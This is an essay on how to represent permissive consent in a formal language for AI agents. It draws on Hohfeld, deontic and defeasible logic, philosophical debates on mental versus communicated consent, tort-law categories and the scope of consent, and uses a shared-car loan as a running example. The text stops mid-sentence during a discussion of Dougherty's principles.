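# Representing human consent in a formal language for AI agents

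## What consent changes and what a formal description must record

Consent here means what philosophers call permissive consent, an act or attitude by which one party permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong the first party. It is why a dinner guest is not a trespasser and a surgeon may cut a patient. People give it daily with a nod or a few words, and they mostly agree afterwards about what they allowed. A program can use only what someone has stored in a form it can check, so anyone who wants software to stay within people's consent must decide which features of that consent to record.

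There is now a practical need to describe consent formally. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user over many steps, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single request can set off a series of smaller actions across several services while the user is away. An agent may also keep acting on consent that has ended. Singh (2022) had already argued in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* that understanding consent would help agents act responsibly towards the people their decisions affect, and identified modelling consent as future work.

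Suppose Ana and Carla jointly own a car, and Ana tells Ben's AI assistant, "Sure, take the car on Saturday to move your boxes, just fill it up." It is correct but incomplete to say that Ben may now take the car. The assistant also needs to know whose objection Ana's consent removes, because Carla might still object.

### Duties, claims and powers

Before Ana spoke, Ben had a duty to particular people not to take the car. If he had driven off, Ana would have had a complaint against him that a passer-by would not. A duty that one party owes to another, who can release them from it, is called a directed duty. The vocabulary for such relations comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), who found that lawyers were using "right" for several different things without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out the four positions Hohfeld distinguished,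 each paired with a position held by another person.

| Position | What it means | Counterpart | In the car loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else has a duty to the holder | Duty | Before her yes, Ana has a claim that Ben leave the car alone |
| Privilege, or liberty | The holder has no duty to refrain | No-claim | After her yes, Ben does Ana no wrong by driving it |
| Power | The holder can alter someone's claims, duties or other positions | Liability | Ana can release Ben from his duty to her |
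| Immunity | Someone else lacks the power to alter the holder's positions | Disability | Ben's cousin cannot give away Ana's claim |

If one party has a claim against another, the second party's duty to the first is the same fact. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025), which develops a logic of what agents bring about over time, uses the same formula for both, so a program needs to store it only once.

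A power is the ability to change the claims and privileges that hold between Ana and Ben at a given moment. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) concludes from Hohfeld that "must" and "may" alone cannot express these relations. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) explains that the designers of eFLINT, a language for writing down norms, similarly wanted to distinguish what someone can physically do, what the norms permit, and what someone has the institutional power to bring about. Ben can physically drive off if the keys are on the hook. A person can also have a power without permission to use it. If Ana has promised her insurer never to lend the car, she is not permitted to say yes to Ben, but if she does, her yes still releases him from his duty to her.

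Permissive consent is the use of such a power. *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* (Healey 2018) holds that when X validly consents to Y's doing something, X cancels a duty that Y owed X not to do it, a duty grounded in a claim of X's. Other things being equal, Y then has a "directed permission", meaning that Y will not wrong X by doing it.

Even if an act will not wrong X, it does not follow that Y may do it. In one of Healey's cases, X lets Y eat her salad, but Y has promised Z not to eat it. Eating it wrongs Z but not X. In another case, the owner of a great painting consents to its destruction. Burning it does not wrong the owner, but it may still be wrong, if people have a duty, owed to nobody in particular, not to destroy great art. Consent can also leave another duty to the person who gave it in place. A patient consents to either of two operations, and the surgeon performs the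 second despite thinking the first is much more likely to be better for the patient. The consent covers the operation, but the surgeon has still failed in a duty of care to the patient.

So the stored line should read "as regards Ana, Ben may take the car" rather than "Ben may take the car". Ana's consent settles only what Ben owes Ana about taking it. It doesn't change his duties under the traffic code or his promise to spend Saturday with his mother, and whether it affects Carla's claim depends on what one joint owner can permit alone. Healey avoids the word "privilege" because writers use it both for owing no duty to X and for owing no duty to anyone.

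Philosophers also disagree about how Ana's consent affects Ben's reasons. The legal philosopher Michelle Dempsey has argued that consent permits the receiver to disregard reasons that rest on the giver's well-being. For example, someone who has consent to throw a punch may disregard the pain it causes. Healey rejects this view, holding instead that a claim gives certain reasons special protection and that consent removes the protection. An assistant built on Dempsey's model could ignore Ana's interests once she had consented, but on Healey's model her consent alone does not seem to permit this.

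### Does the claim go, or does it stay with an exception?

On the classic account, set out in Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990), the person who gives consent loses a claim and the person who receives it gains a privilege. When Ana says yes to Ben, she waives her claim that he leave the car alone.

Manson disagrees in *The Scope of Consent*, arguing that the rights of someone who consents stay in place, with a limited exception for some people to do some things. In *Permissive consent* (2016), he describes the background as a set of conditional norms of the form "S may not do X, unless R consents", and contrasts consent with abandonment. A traveller who leaves a bag at the airport and decides not to go back for it has given up her right to it in general, so anyone who picks it up does her no wrong. Ana has not abandoned her right to the car, so if Ben's neighbour took it on Saturday,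 he would wrong her exactly as he would have on Friday.

The philosopher Hallie Liberto goes further in her book *Green Light Ethics* (2022). On Ichikawa's reconstruction in *Review of Green Light Ethics, by Hallie Liberto* (2023), each person has authority over certain domains, such as their body and their home, and has a right that others act there only in accordance with that authority. Someone who consents exercises this authority and keeps it throughout. Waiver occurs in other cases, such as when property changes hands, but then the act falls outside the giver's domain.

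Some of this dispute is about how finely to divide rights. Chadha (2021), in *Conditional Consent*, follows Thomson but treats a general right over one's property as made up of many specific claims, each against a specific interaction by a specific person. Waiving one leaves the rest in place. On this view, "Ana waived one claim" and "Ana made one exception to her right" seem to describe the same change. Liberto's point still applies, because she denies that Ana loses even the narrow right. On her account, Ben's drive stays under Ana's control throughout. A defender of waiver could reply that Ana does lose the claim but keeps a separate power to get it back.

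The pictures suggest different designs for a program that stores rights. On the waiver picture, the natural design is a list of claims from which consent deletes an entry. Deletion is awkward because the program has to rebuild the entry if Ana changes her mind. The list also can't be complete, because, as Manson observes, one consent covers indefinitely many particular acts (a left turn at this junction, a right at that one). Deleting a single broad entry instead would give away too much. On the exception picture, the rule "nobody takes this car without its owners' consent" never changes. The program adds an entry for Ana's yes and checks the rule and the entries together. Selling the car would change who counts as an owner, but lending it does not.

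The second design is better for storage, but this does not settle the philosophical question, because a waiver program with very fine-grained claims and a full history of deletions could answer queries in the same way.

### Things that look like consent

A chat log contains plenty of sentences that resemble Ana's and permit nothing, or do something besides permitting.

A person can agree to something without giving permission. In an example adapted from Manson, Ana agrees to cut Ben's grass. She has taken on a job, but she has not given Ben permission to cut hers. Manson adds that permission can also cover things a person has not agreed to. Suppose a patient lets a clinician take blood and does not know that the syringe was made in Scotland. The patient has not agreed to a Scottish syringe, but the clinician is still permitted to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*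 draws a similar distinction in law, listing consent with gifts and wills among acts that one side can perform alone and treating contracts as agreements.

A promise shifts rights in the opposite direction from consent. If Ana promises Ben the car for Saturday, Ben gains a claim and Ana loses a liberty, so she wrongs him if she drives it to the coast that morning. If she only permits him to take it, she can still drive it to the coast without wronging him. Thomson thinks everyday permission usually includes a promise not to interfere, as when someone says "Feel free to eat it" about a salad. "Sure, take the car" probably works the same way, in which case the assistant has both a permission and a promise to store. Thomson also distinguishes consent that gives someone powers. If Ana had said "do what you like with it", Ben might have been able to give the car away.

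Requests are easy to confuse with consent in a database because they can contain the same terms. Suppose Ben's assistant writes to Ana, "May Ben take the car on Saturday?", and she never answers. The message names both parties, the act and the day, but it leaves their rights and duties unchanged. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of the modern logic of norms, accordingly excludes requests, advice and warnings from his class of norms in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*.

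Consent also differs from wanting. In a case from Manson's *Permissive consent*, a woman very much wants a suitor to kiss her hand, but she says no when he asks because a richer suitor is watching. He kisses it anyway, and Manson holds that he wrongs her even though she wanted the kiss. Philosophers who locate consent in the mind would reply that she had privately dropped her objection. People also consent reluctantly to things they do not want, as the least bad option.

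Stating a preference usually does not give permission. If Ana says she would rather Ben took her car than her bicycle, he may not infer that he can take either. Liberto allows an exception when the less preferred option is something the other person is already free to do. Suppose Ana freely tells Ben that she would rather have him in her house than see him wear his ugly sweater. Ben needs no permission to wear the sweater, so Liberto counts her remark as consent to his coming in. The exception does not cover the car and the bicycle because Ben needs Ana's permission to take either one.

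### Obligation, prohibition and two kinds of permission

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, supplies the notation. Oφ means that φ is obligatory, Fφ that φ is forbidden, and Pφ that φ is permitted. On the traditional scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out with other letters, obligation defines the other two (¬ means "not"):

- Fφ = O¬φ: to forbid something is to oblige people not to do it.
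- Pφ = ¬O¬φ: a thing is permitted when there is no obligation not to do it.

The formulas also include the parties, to show who owes what to whom. O(Ben, Ana, φ) means that Ben owes it to Ana that φ, and F(Ben, Ana, φ) means that he owes it to her that not-φ.

Von Wright thought it debatable whether "may" can be defined in terms of "must not", so he kept a separate symbol, P, for permission. This doubt matters a good deal for consent. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, distinguish weak permission, where a set of norms does not forbid the act, from strong permission, where some norm explicitly allows it.

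A Hohfeldian privilege is only a weak permission with a direction added, as *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) points out, so it is a poor record of consent. Anyone may pick up a shell on a beach, because nobody has a claim against it. If Ana consents to something Ben wants to do, he has a privilege toward her too. The two privileges have the same form, ¬O(Ben, Ana, ¬φ), but only the second depends on Ana's consent and ends if she withdraws it.

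Weak permission can also result from missing information. Governatori and colleagues describe a park with one rule that bars vehicles and another that requires them to enter in an emergency. When an ambulance arrives in an emergency and neither rule has priority, their logic derives neither obligation. Entering and staying out are then both weakly permitted, although nobody decided to permit either. An assistant that treated weak permission as consent would likewise conclude that Ben may borrow anything whose owner it had failed to look up.

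Strong permission avoids this, because it needs a rule that supports it. In the notation of Governatori and colleagues, the arrow marks a defeasible rule, one whose conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it, and the letter on the arrow shows whether the rule yields an obligation or a permission. The loan might look like this:

```
r1:  AnasCar          ⇒O  ¬BenTakesCar
r2:  AnaConsentsToBen ⇒P  BenTakesCar
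r2 > r1
```

The first rule is the standing prohibition. The second permits Ben to take the car if Ana consents, and the last line gives it priority over the first. If the fact that Ana consents is removed, the prohibition applies again without any other change, so consent works as an exception to it. The P on the second arrow marks a permission, so Ben may take the car or leave it. An O there would oblige him to take it once Ana consented. The logic allows a permission to act and a permission not to act to hold together.

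An explicit (strong) permission is worth storing even when no prohibition is recorded, because it can prevent a later prohibition from applying, as Governatori and colleagues note. Strong permission is broader than consent. For example, a road sign that allows U-turns gives drivers strong permission without anyone's consent. With consent, the permission comes from someone who has power over the duty, normally the person to whom the receiver owed it, so the record must include who gave it.

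### The three questions and the bare record

Chadha lists what must be true for one person to give another morally valid consent to an action. There must be an act of consent. That act must be valid, which for Chadha requires an adult of sound mind whom nobody has coerced or deceived. And the action must fall within the consent's scope. The assistant therefore has three questions about Ben's Saturday:

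1. Did Ana give consent?
2. Was her consent valid?
3. Does what Ben is about to do fall within its scope?

If Ana has not validly consented to what Ben wants to do, his duty to her is unchanged, but the sensible next step depends on the reason. If someone else sent the message from Ana's phone, she has given no consent and the assistant can still ask her. If Ben threatened her, a second yes under the same threat is no more valid than the first. If Ben wants to drive to another country, Ana may have validly consented to something else.

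The acts a person describes when giving consent can differ from the acts the consent permits. In an example from Chadha, Penelope owns a car and wrongly believes that she also owns a pen, which belongs to Rex. She tells Quintin that he may borrow the car and use the pen, but her consent permits him only to borrow the car. A record therefore needs one field for the act the giver described and another for what the consent permits.

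Von Wright's analysis of norms supplies some of the fields. He distinguishes a norm's authority (who issues it), subject (who receives it), content (what it is about), character (whether it is an "ought", a "may" or a "must not"), condition of application, and the occasion it is for. In the car loan, Ana is the authority, Ben is the subject, taking the car is the content, and the character is "may". Consent also needs fields for what can defeat it, end it or pass it on.

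| Field | Car loan |
|---|---|
| Consent-giver | Ana |
| Consent-receiver | Ben |
| Act | Take the car |
| Act of consent | |
| Scope | |
| Conditions | |
| Purpose | |
| Time | |
| Withdrawal | |
| Standing | |
| Validity | |
| Delegation | |

Ana mentioned Saturday, the boxes and the fuel, which bear on several of the blanks. But it is hard to tell from her words alone whether "just fill it up" is a condition, a request or part of a bargain. Until someone works that out, a blank under "Conditions" must mean "unknown". A program that read it as "none" would assume Ana had given permission without conditions, only because its own records were incomplete.

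## What counts as giving consent

The field for the act of consent in Ben's record is still empty. The right entry depends on how Ana released Ben from his duty. She may have done it by speaking to the assistant. Or she may have done it a moment earlier, when she made up her mind, in which case what she said only let the assistant know. The difference matters when Ana decides but tells nobody, or says yes without meaning it.

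### In the mind or in the open

The argument that consent is a mental state starts from the value people place on deciding who may touch them or use their things. Having to announce each decision would make this control harder to exercise, so the decision alone should be enough. Woodard sets this out as the "Autonomy Argument" in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*. Threats lend the argument some support, since a nod made under a death threat looks exactly like a free nod but permits nothing. A natural explanation is that the frightened person lacks the attitude that consent requires.

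Defenders disagree about which attitude that is. As Keiser (2022) reports in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, Heidi Hurd takes it to be an intention that the other person act, Peter Westen a state of acquiescence, and Larry Alexander a waiver of the right to complain. Hurd's proposal has the most problems. Ana can let Ben take the car while hoping that he will hire a van instead. And as Manson points out in *Permissive consent*, it is puzzling how anyone could intend, rather than wish for, another person's action. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that words and gestures are evidence of the waiver, not part of it. Hurd accepts that, if consent is a mental state, someone whose disability prevents her from communicating at all can still consent, even if nobody could ever find out.

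The philosopher Tom Dougherty argued against this view in 2015. Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, describes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Consent resembles promising, and a promise requires communication.
2. Consent can do its work only if people can hold each other to account. If Ben takes the car against Ana's will, she must be able to confront him and expect him to make it up to her.
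3. That takes a common belief about whether she consented. Each of them must believe it and believe that the other does too.
4. Creating such a belief takes public behaviour, which is typically communication.

Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, restates the conclusion with a concession: consent always requires public behaviour, but only high-stakes consent requires communication.

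If consent also required the other person to understand the message, Ana's power to give it would depend on luck, because her email might land in a spam filter (an example from Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers*, 2022). Dougherty's later book, *The Scope of Consent*, therefore drops any such requirement. As Woodard explains, the giver must deliberately express her will, by expressing permission or issuing a directive such as a request or an invitation. Ana's sentence, "Take the car", qualifies because it is a directive.

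Manson reaches a similar view by comparing consent to orders. A colonel gives an order by doing something that she intends her soldiers to recognise as an order, and she intends their new duty to depend on that recognition. If she unwittingly presses "send" on a prepared message that reads "attack now", she has given no order, though her troops will think she has. Consent has the same structure, except that it removes a reason not to act. Ana has to do something intended to get Ben to recognise that she is permitting him to act, so she can't consent entirely in her head. The attempt need not succeed, though. If an owner leaves a note saying "Feel free to take the Bonneville for a spin" and her friend takes the motorcycle without seeing the note, the friend is blameworthy but does not wrong her.

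Renzo tests a closely related argument with the case of a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father can't reach him and doesn't want him to become a thief, so he silently consents. Renzo thinks this consent is valid, although the son still shows disrespect by not asking. Others might call it forgiveness instead. Renzo admits that intuitions will differ, so he relies on the argument from autonomy that a father who can consent silently has more control over whether his son wrongs him.

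Goodin (2024), in *Consent as an act of commitment*, holds that consent requires both an internal and an external act. Ana commits herself to letting Ben take the car through the internal act, and commits herself to Ben through the external one. Each commitment lasts until she undoes it with a similar act, so a passing wish on Friday that she had kept the car to herself would presumably not withdraw her consent.

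### The abandoned suitcase and the yes that nobody meant

Defenders of the mental view often appeal to abandonment. If the traveller at the airport gave up her right to her suitcase by silently deciding to leave it there, then a silent decision should also be enough for the smaller change of letting one person use it. Alexander's example is a lawn mower that Jane leaves in her driveway, intending never to claim it again. Jim takes it, believing that it is still hers. Alexander holds that Jim has attempted theft but has not stolen anything.

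Dougherty doubts that people can abandon property silently, by a private decision alone. In one example, Harriet leaves a scarf at Ian's party, ignores his message about it and decides the scarf isn't worth the trip. Later she changes her mind and writes to arrange a time to collect it. Surely she is claiming her own scarf, not asking Ian for a present. But abandonment is final, so if her private decision had been enough, the scarf would no longer be hers to claim. Dougherty adds that the law typically requires an act of relinquishment as well as an intention to abandon.

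The scarf example weakens the analogy more than it weakens the mental view. Silent abandonment looks wrong here because Harriet could not undo it. Ana can usually withdraw consent, so a defender of silent consent can say that Ana gave Ben permission in her head on Thursday and withdrew it in her head on Friday. This may be an unattractive view of permission, but the example does not refute it.

Manson gives an example of a "yes" without the attitude. A woman owns a vintage motorcycle that she believes is broken, and her boss asks to ride it. To please her boss, she says "Sure, no problem", planning to look surprised when it won't start. It starts, and the boss rides off. Manson thinks the boss does her no wrong even though she never waived anything in her mind, and most readers will probably agree.

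One reply is that she consented on the condition that the motorcycle worked. Manson answers by supposing that she had disabled it herself so that she could make the offer safely. It would then be odd to think she had privately decided what her boss may do with a working motorcycle. Renzo defends the mental view better by arguing that someone who intentionally misleads another person into believing she consents forfeits the claim that her consent would have waived. The boss therefore does nothing wrong, even though she did not consent.

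Suppose instead that Ana accidentally taps a suggested reply, "Sure!", while putting her phone away. She has not misled anyone on purpose, so she forfeits nothing. She also lacks the attitude of consent that Alexander's account requires and the intention to permit something that Manson's requires. Dougherty's account requires deliberate behaviour, although Woodard notes that Dougherty is tentatively willing to drop that requirement. So the main theories agree that Ana has not consented, even though the message in the assistant's log looks exactly like consent.

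Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, agree with Dougherty that a promise needs communication, but reject his claim that consent does too. They hold that consent is just an attitude, which changes what others may do whether or not anyone hears of it. (Manson reads Westen's earlier book as not going as far as this last claim.) Renzo mentions one possible reason for the difference between promises and consent, which is that many people think the other party must accept a promise but need not accept consent. His main objection is that modelling consent on promising already assumes that it needs communication, just as modelling it on abandonment assumes that it doesn't. This seems right, so neither comparison settles whether consent needs communication.

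In an example from Alexander and colleagues, Jane wants Jim at her party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim that he is not welcome, but Jim comes anyway. Dougherty replies that Jane publicly expressed her decision by telling Ken, so a behavioural view can count Jim as having her consent. Ben's assistant would be in Ken's position if it reported Ana's yes to Ben as a no. Ben would still have her permission on either view, unless consent requires that he receive the message.

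### Kinds of consent in tort law

Courts have developed several categories of consent in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Simons (2026) argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law* that controversies about consent arise partly from failing to distinguish such categories. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) brought tort categories into research on human–robot interaction in *When Exceptions are the Norm*. They treat actual consent as a willingness in the mind, which a person may show in words (express consent) or by conduct (inferred consent). The other categories cover cases where that willingness is missing or in doubt.

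| Kind | Case | What the actor knows or believes | What it excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | A diner tells the waiter, "You may take my plate" | The diner is willing, because she said so | Taking the plate is no wrong |
| Inferred | A diner pushes her plate away as the waiter approaches | The diner is willing, judging by what she does | Taking the plate is no wrong |
| Apparent | After a meeting, a man shakes the hand of someone who objects to touch | He reasonably but falsely believes that she is willing | He escapes liability, but the act remains wrong |
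| Presumed | A bystander pushes a child out of the path of traffic and the child's arm breaks | The child has not consented but would, if there were time to ask | The bystander escapes liability for the push |
| Constructive | A police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident | The driver objects, but a reasonable person would consent | The officer escapes liability for holding the driver |
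| Reluctant | A taxi takes a route that its passenger associates with past trauma, and she says nothing | The driver hears no objection but may see signs of distress | The driver may have a legal defence, but should look for another route |

Even express consent takes some interpretation. "Take my plate" is an instruction, and the waiter infers permission from it because it makes no sense to tell someone to do something without allowing it. Ana's "take the car" works the same way. In another restaurant case, the maître d' offers to take a guest's coat by walking up and saying "May I?", and the guest holds out his arms. Neither mentions the coat, but both know that the guest has permitted the maître d' to remove it and has not agreed to a pat-down.

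Apparent consent depends on what the actor knows. If the man at the meeting had known that his colleague objects to touch, he would not have had apparent consent to shake hands, despite the custom. The accidental "Sure!" from Ana's phone also counts as apparent consent, as long as Ben and the assistant have no reason to suspect it was an accident.

With presumed consent, the actor knows that nobody has consented. The child in traffic is an awkward example, since Sarathy and colleagues say that children lack the capacity to consent. In their other, clearer example, a stranger taps someone on the shoulder to ask for directions. There is no emergency, but the contact is minor and customary.

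Presumed consent matters for AI agents because they may become good at predicting what people would allow. Renzo discusses a case by Mollie Gerver in which Katya's neighbour is abroad and a hurricane threatens his porch. Katya can save it only by entering his property, and she infers that he would let her. Renzo thinks it may well be permissible for her to go in, but that she would not be acting on the neighbour's consent, because she would have drawn the same inference if the neighbour had decided on a whim to keep her out. Renzo holds that this matters even if inference proved more accurate in the long run than looking for signs of actual decisions, because respecting people's autonomy means responding to what they have decided. A model that predicted Ana's answers almost perfectly would therefore give the assistant grounds only for presuming consent.

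Constructive consent is not actual consent. The driver at the accident has said no, but the officer may still legally hold him. A record that he consented would be false, so the program should store the officer's legal authority instead.

The silent taxi passenger raises the question of how willing a person has to be. In *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent* (*Cognition*, 2025), Garzón, Suárez and Hannikainen investigated what people ordinarily convey when they express consent. They collected judgments from a total of 1,232 participants about whether expressions of consent sounded acceptable in context and what one could infer from them, and they also used natural language processing. They found that people associate consent with being the recipient of someone else's action, and that consent suggests an instrumental desire, a wish for the act as a means to something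 else. For example, a patient who consents to an operation typically wants it for the sake of her health. Sex was the only case in which participants rejected this kind of desire as an adequate standard.

These findings are about how people understand expressions of consent, so they cannot show whether Alexander or Dougherty is right. They do suggest that an assistant should not treat a lack of enthusiasm as a lack of consent to the use of a car. Ana, for example, may be lending Ben hers only because he helped her move last year. The taxi passenger, by contrast, has not expressed even grudging acceptance.

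### Acting wrongly and acting culpably

The man who shakes his colleague's hand has good reason to think she has consented, but she has not. Alexander holds that whether someone acts wrongly depends on whether consent existed, while his culpability depends on what he had reason to believe about it. This gives four results for Ben and the car.

| | Ben has good reason to believe that Ana consented | Ben has no good reason to believe it |
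|---|---|---|
| Ana consented | Neither wrong nor culpable | Culpable, but not wrong |
| Ana did not consent | Wrong, but not culpable | Wrong and culpable |

Manson relies on the same distinction for the unread note. The disputed result is at the top right, where Ben takes the car without any sign of permission but Ana has decided to let him.

Keiser argues that Ben may wrong Ana even then. Someone who points a partly loaded gun at another person and pulls the trigger wrongs that person even if the chamber is empty. Ben can likewise owe Ana one duty not to go against her will and another not to run an unjustified risk of doing so. Her attitude releases him from the first, and her behaviour can release him from the second by giving him evidence of that attitude. How much evidence he needs depends on the context, and strangers may need an outward sign where old friends do not. Keiser rejects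 hybrid theories, which treat consent as a single thing made of attitude and behaviour together, because they make going against someone's will the same wrong as running an unjustified risk of it.

Alexander and colleagues use the distinction against Dougherty. Their cases concern sex, but the same argument applies to the car. Ben might take it knowing that Ana has silently decided to let him, or knowing that she objects. If consent requires communication, he knowingly acts without consent in both cases and seems equally culpable, which is hard to believe. Dougherty answers that some impermissible acts are worse than others, as murder is worse than stealing a pear. On this view, taking the car without expressed permission is wrong, but taking it against Ana's will is much worse. For sexual offences, Dougherty suggests that a legal code could define both "mental consent" and "behavioral consent"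 and punish acting without mental consent more severely.

Both camps therefore end up tracking the same two things. They disagree about which one should be called "consent", but a program doesn't have to settle that. Singh observes that writing on consent is mostly about judging past actions, as a court does when it rules on a violation, while an agent also has to decide what to do next. The assistant can go only by its evidence when it makes that decision, but when Ana reviews it afterwards, she will also want to know whether she had in fact consented.

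### The fact, the evidence and silence

In the rules for the car loan, Ben's permission followed from the fact that Ana consents. The assistant can't observe that fact directly if consent is an attitude, and if consent is an expression of will, the assistant still has to work out whether she meant to express anything. It therefore needs rules that lead from evidence to the fact. In the same notation, with no letter on the arrow because these rules conclude that something is so and not that someone must or may act:

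```
r3:  AnaSaysYes         ⇒   AnaConsentsToBen
r4:  AnaTappedByMistake ⇒  ¬AnaConsentsToBen
r4 > r3
```

If the assistant has her "Sure!" and no sign of a mistake, it concludes that she consents. If she writes on Sunday to say that her thumb slipped, r4 defeats r3 and the conclusion changes, but the evidence stays the same because a message did arrive on Friday. If the program had a single field for the evidence and the conclusion, it would have to either delete the message that excuses Ben or keep recording consent she never gave. Two fields let it store "no" as the fact and keep the message as the reason Ben thought she had consented.

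Silence is neither consent nor refusal. If Ana never answers the question "May Ben take the car on Saturday?", the assistant has no grounds for storing a yes. Dougherty accepts that a mere failure to protest is too ambiguous to be consent, and the example of the taxi passenger shows why. Many programs treat whatever they cannot prove as false, which would wrongly turn her silence into a refusal. On an ordinary Saturday this makes no difference to what Ben may do, since the standing prohibition applies either way. It would matter if a flood were about to reach the parked car and nobody could contact Ana. Ben could reasonably presume that she would want him to move it, but not if she had already refused exactly that. A refusal also answers the assistant's question, while silence leaves it open, which affects when an agent should ask again.

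The fact of consent therefore needs three possible values: "yes", "no" and "unknown". Silence can still count as evidence when something gives it a meaning. For example, if Ana and Ben have agreed that he may take the car on any Saturday unless he hears from her, her silence means "yes", and the program should store the agreement with that value. Sarathy and colleagues also distinguish refusing consent from withholding it, as when a diner holds her palm over her glass and tells the waiter "not yet". This counts as "no" for the moment, and the evidence entry can record her hint that he should come back later.

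For Ben's Saturday, the fact under Ana's name is "yes" and the evidence is her sentence to the assistant. Nobody has asked Carla, so the fact under her name is "unknown" and the evidence is blank.

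## Scope: which acts are permitted

The record now shows that Ana has consented, but not the scope of her consent, which is the set of acts it permits. For any act outside that scope, Ben is in the same position as someone with no consent. In *People v. Hutchings*, a California appeal case from 1966, a man had permission to drive a car to a particular home for a limited time. Police arrested him about four hours after the time ran out, a long way from that home, and the court held that he was driving without the owner's consent.

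### Wording and scope

Manson's handbook chapter, which shares the title *The Scope of Consent* with Dougherty's book, separates the content of an act of consent from its scope. The content is what the act aims to permit, usually expressed with the word "may", as in "Ben may take the car". The scope is what the act actually permits. If Ben threatens Ana until she signs a form, the form is still about her car and not her bicycle, but it permits nothing. Manson compares such a form to a forged theatre ticket, which is void even though it is for a particular show, such as *The Phantom of the Opera* rather than *Chicago*.

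The literal meaning of a permission can also differ from its scope when nobody has done anything wrong. If Ana tells Ben "Take the car", her words literally cover driving it into a lake, which she has not permitted. They don't mention moving the driver's seat, but Ben may obviously do that.

The scope has to consist of act types, which are kinds of act that someone can perform on many occasions and in many ways. In Manson's example, a man borrows a camera while wearing a tie with eagles on it. If he had worn his tie with beagles on it, he would have performed a different particular act, but the owner's consent would have covered that act too. Consent is therefore what Manson calls "open-but-bounded", like asking a shopkeeper for five red apples. The shopkeeper may choose which apples to give, but they must be red and there must be five of them.

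Biobanks store human samples and reuse them in research that nobody had planned when the donors signed up. People disagree about whether a donor can permit a study that nobody can yet describe. Manson argues that, as far as consent alone goes, she clearly can, because everyone who consents is ignorant of many facts about what will happen. Someone who lends a camera, for example, doesn't know what pictures the borrower will take. A donor who permits research permits studies that don't exist yet, but she does not permit the biobank to sell her data or pass it to the police or an insurer. For Manson, the harder question comes from the separate doctrine of *informed* consent, which obliges researchers to give donors specific information before they decide.

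To record an open-but-bounded scope, a program has to store a test that it can apply to each new act as it comes up.

### The Scottish syringe and the kiss

The patient who let a clinician take her blood permitted the use of a Scottish syringe without knowing it was Scottish. Manson uses another case to argue against explaining this by what she would have decided if she had known. A woman consents to casual sex with a man who takes it as the start of a relationship and pesters her for weeks. She would have refused if she had known all this, but her consent was still valid.

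Manson's own explanation relies on background norms. The patient has to know that the clinician will puncture her skin, and intend to allow it, because there is a norm against doing that without consent. She doesn't have to know that the syringe is Scottish, since no norm prohibits using Scottish things. The scope of consent is then the set of otherwise prohibited acts that the giver has the power to permit and intends to permit, for the people she has in mind. Similarly, Ana has to know that Ben will drive her car, but not that he will listen to the football on the way.

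But the patient can make the syringe's origin matter. Suppose she has a phobia of Scottish objects and tells the clinician not to use one on her. This creates a local prohibition, and a clinician who doesn't know where her syringe came from has to find out before she goes ahead. If the patient could easily have mentioned the phobia but kept quiet, whether using a Scottish syringe wrongs her depends on what consent is. For those who locate consent in the mind, the clinician wrongs her, perhaps blamelessly. For those who think consent takes an outward act, the clinician doesn't wrong her, because the patient's act of consent didn't include the restriction.

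Manson's other well-known case concerns timing. A man asks, "May I kiss you?", and the woman says, "Oh yes, darling, do!" He runs out of the room, comes back twenty years later and claims his kiss. He is obviously not entitled to it, although nothing she said ruled it out. According to Manson, people rely on shared background knowledge when they consent, just as they do when they order apples, and anyone who wants something unusual ought to say so. People therefore don't expect to have to add "within the next minute or so" when they agree to a kiss.

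This settles the twenty-year case, but Manson also asks about a week's holiday, a forty-minute bike ride and a quick trip round the block. Shared knowledge probably doesn't settle all of these. So a test for scope needs the same three possible answers as a test for whether consent exists: yes, no, or impossible to tell without asking.

### Dougherty's three principles

Manson holds that the scope of consent depends partly on the giver's intentions and partly on a shared background. Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* compares three principles for determining scope when the two conflict.

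**Intentions.** On the Permissive Intention Principle, an act falls within the scope if and only if the giver intends to release the receiver from the duty not to do it. The argument for this principle extends the argument from autonomy, since controlling whether one consents has little value without also controlling what one consents to. Ana can't think about every possible drive separately, but she doesn't need to, because her intentions divide the possible interactions into those she means to permit and the rest, as Dougherty's chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* explains.

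The main objection to the principle comes from cases where the person consenting is mistaken. In an example from Woodard, a host says, "Please, bring your dog!", believing that her guest's dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. The guest may surely bring the dog, and this seems true even if the host privately intended to keep Labradors out. Woodard notes that a defender of the principle could say that the host has not consented to the Labrador but the guest is blameless. This answer is consistent, but it implies that the guest wronged the host by doing exactly what she asked.

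**Communication.** Under the Successful Communication Principle, an act is within the scope of consent when the receiver correctly interprets the giver's behaviour as intended to permit it. The argument is that if Ben takes the car for reasons unconnected with Ana's yes, she hasn't really controlled what he does. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* supports a similar view about when consent is valid. It holds that the giver and the receiver must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change, and that successful communication produces this understanding.

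An unread note lending a friend the car would then permit nothing, which Dougherty finds counterintuitive. Danielle Bromwich, reviewing *The Scope of Consent* in 2023, thinks this may be a point in the principle's favour. If the note slips behind a shelf, the friend has no good reason to think he may take the car, so he couldn't justify taking it. The Labrador case is still a problem even if Bromwich is right about the note, because the principle also requires the giver to intend to permit the act.

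**Evidence.** Dougherty's own proposal is the Due Diligence Principle. On the wording quoted by Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, an act falls within the scope at a given time if and only if:

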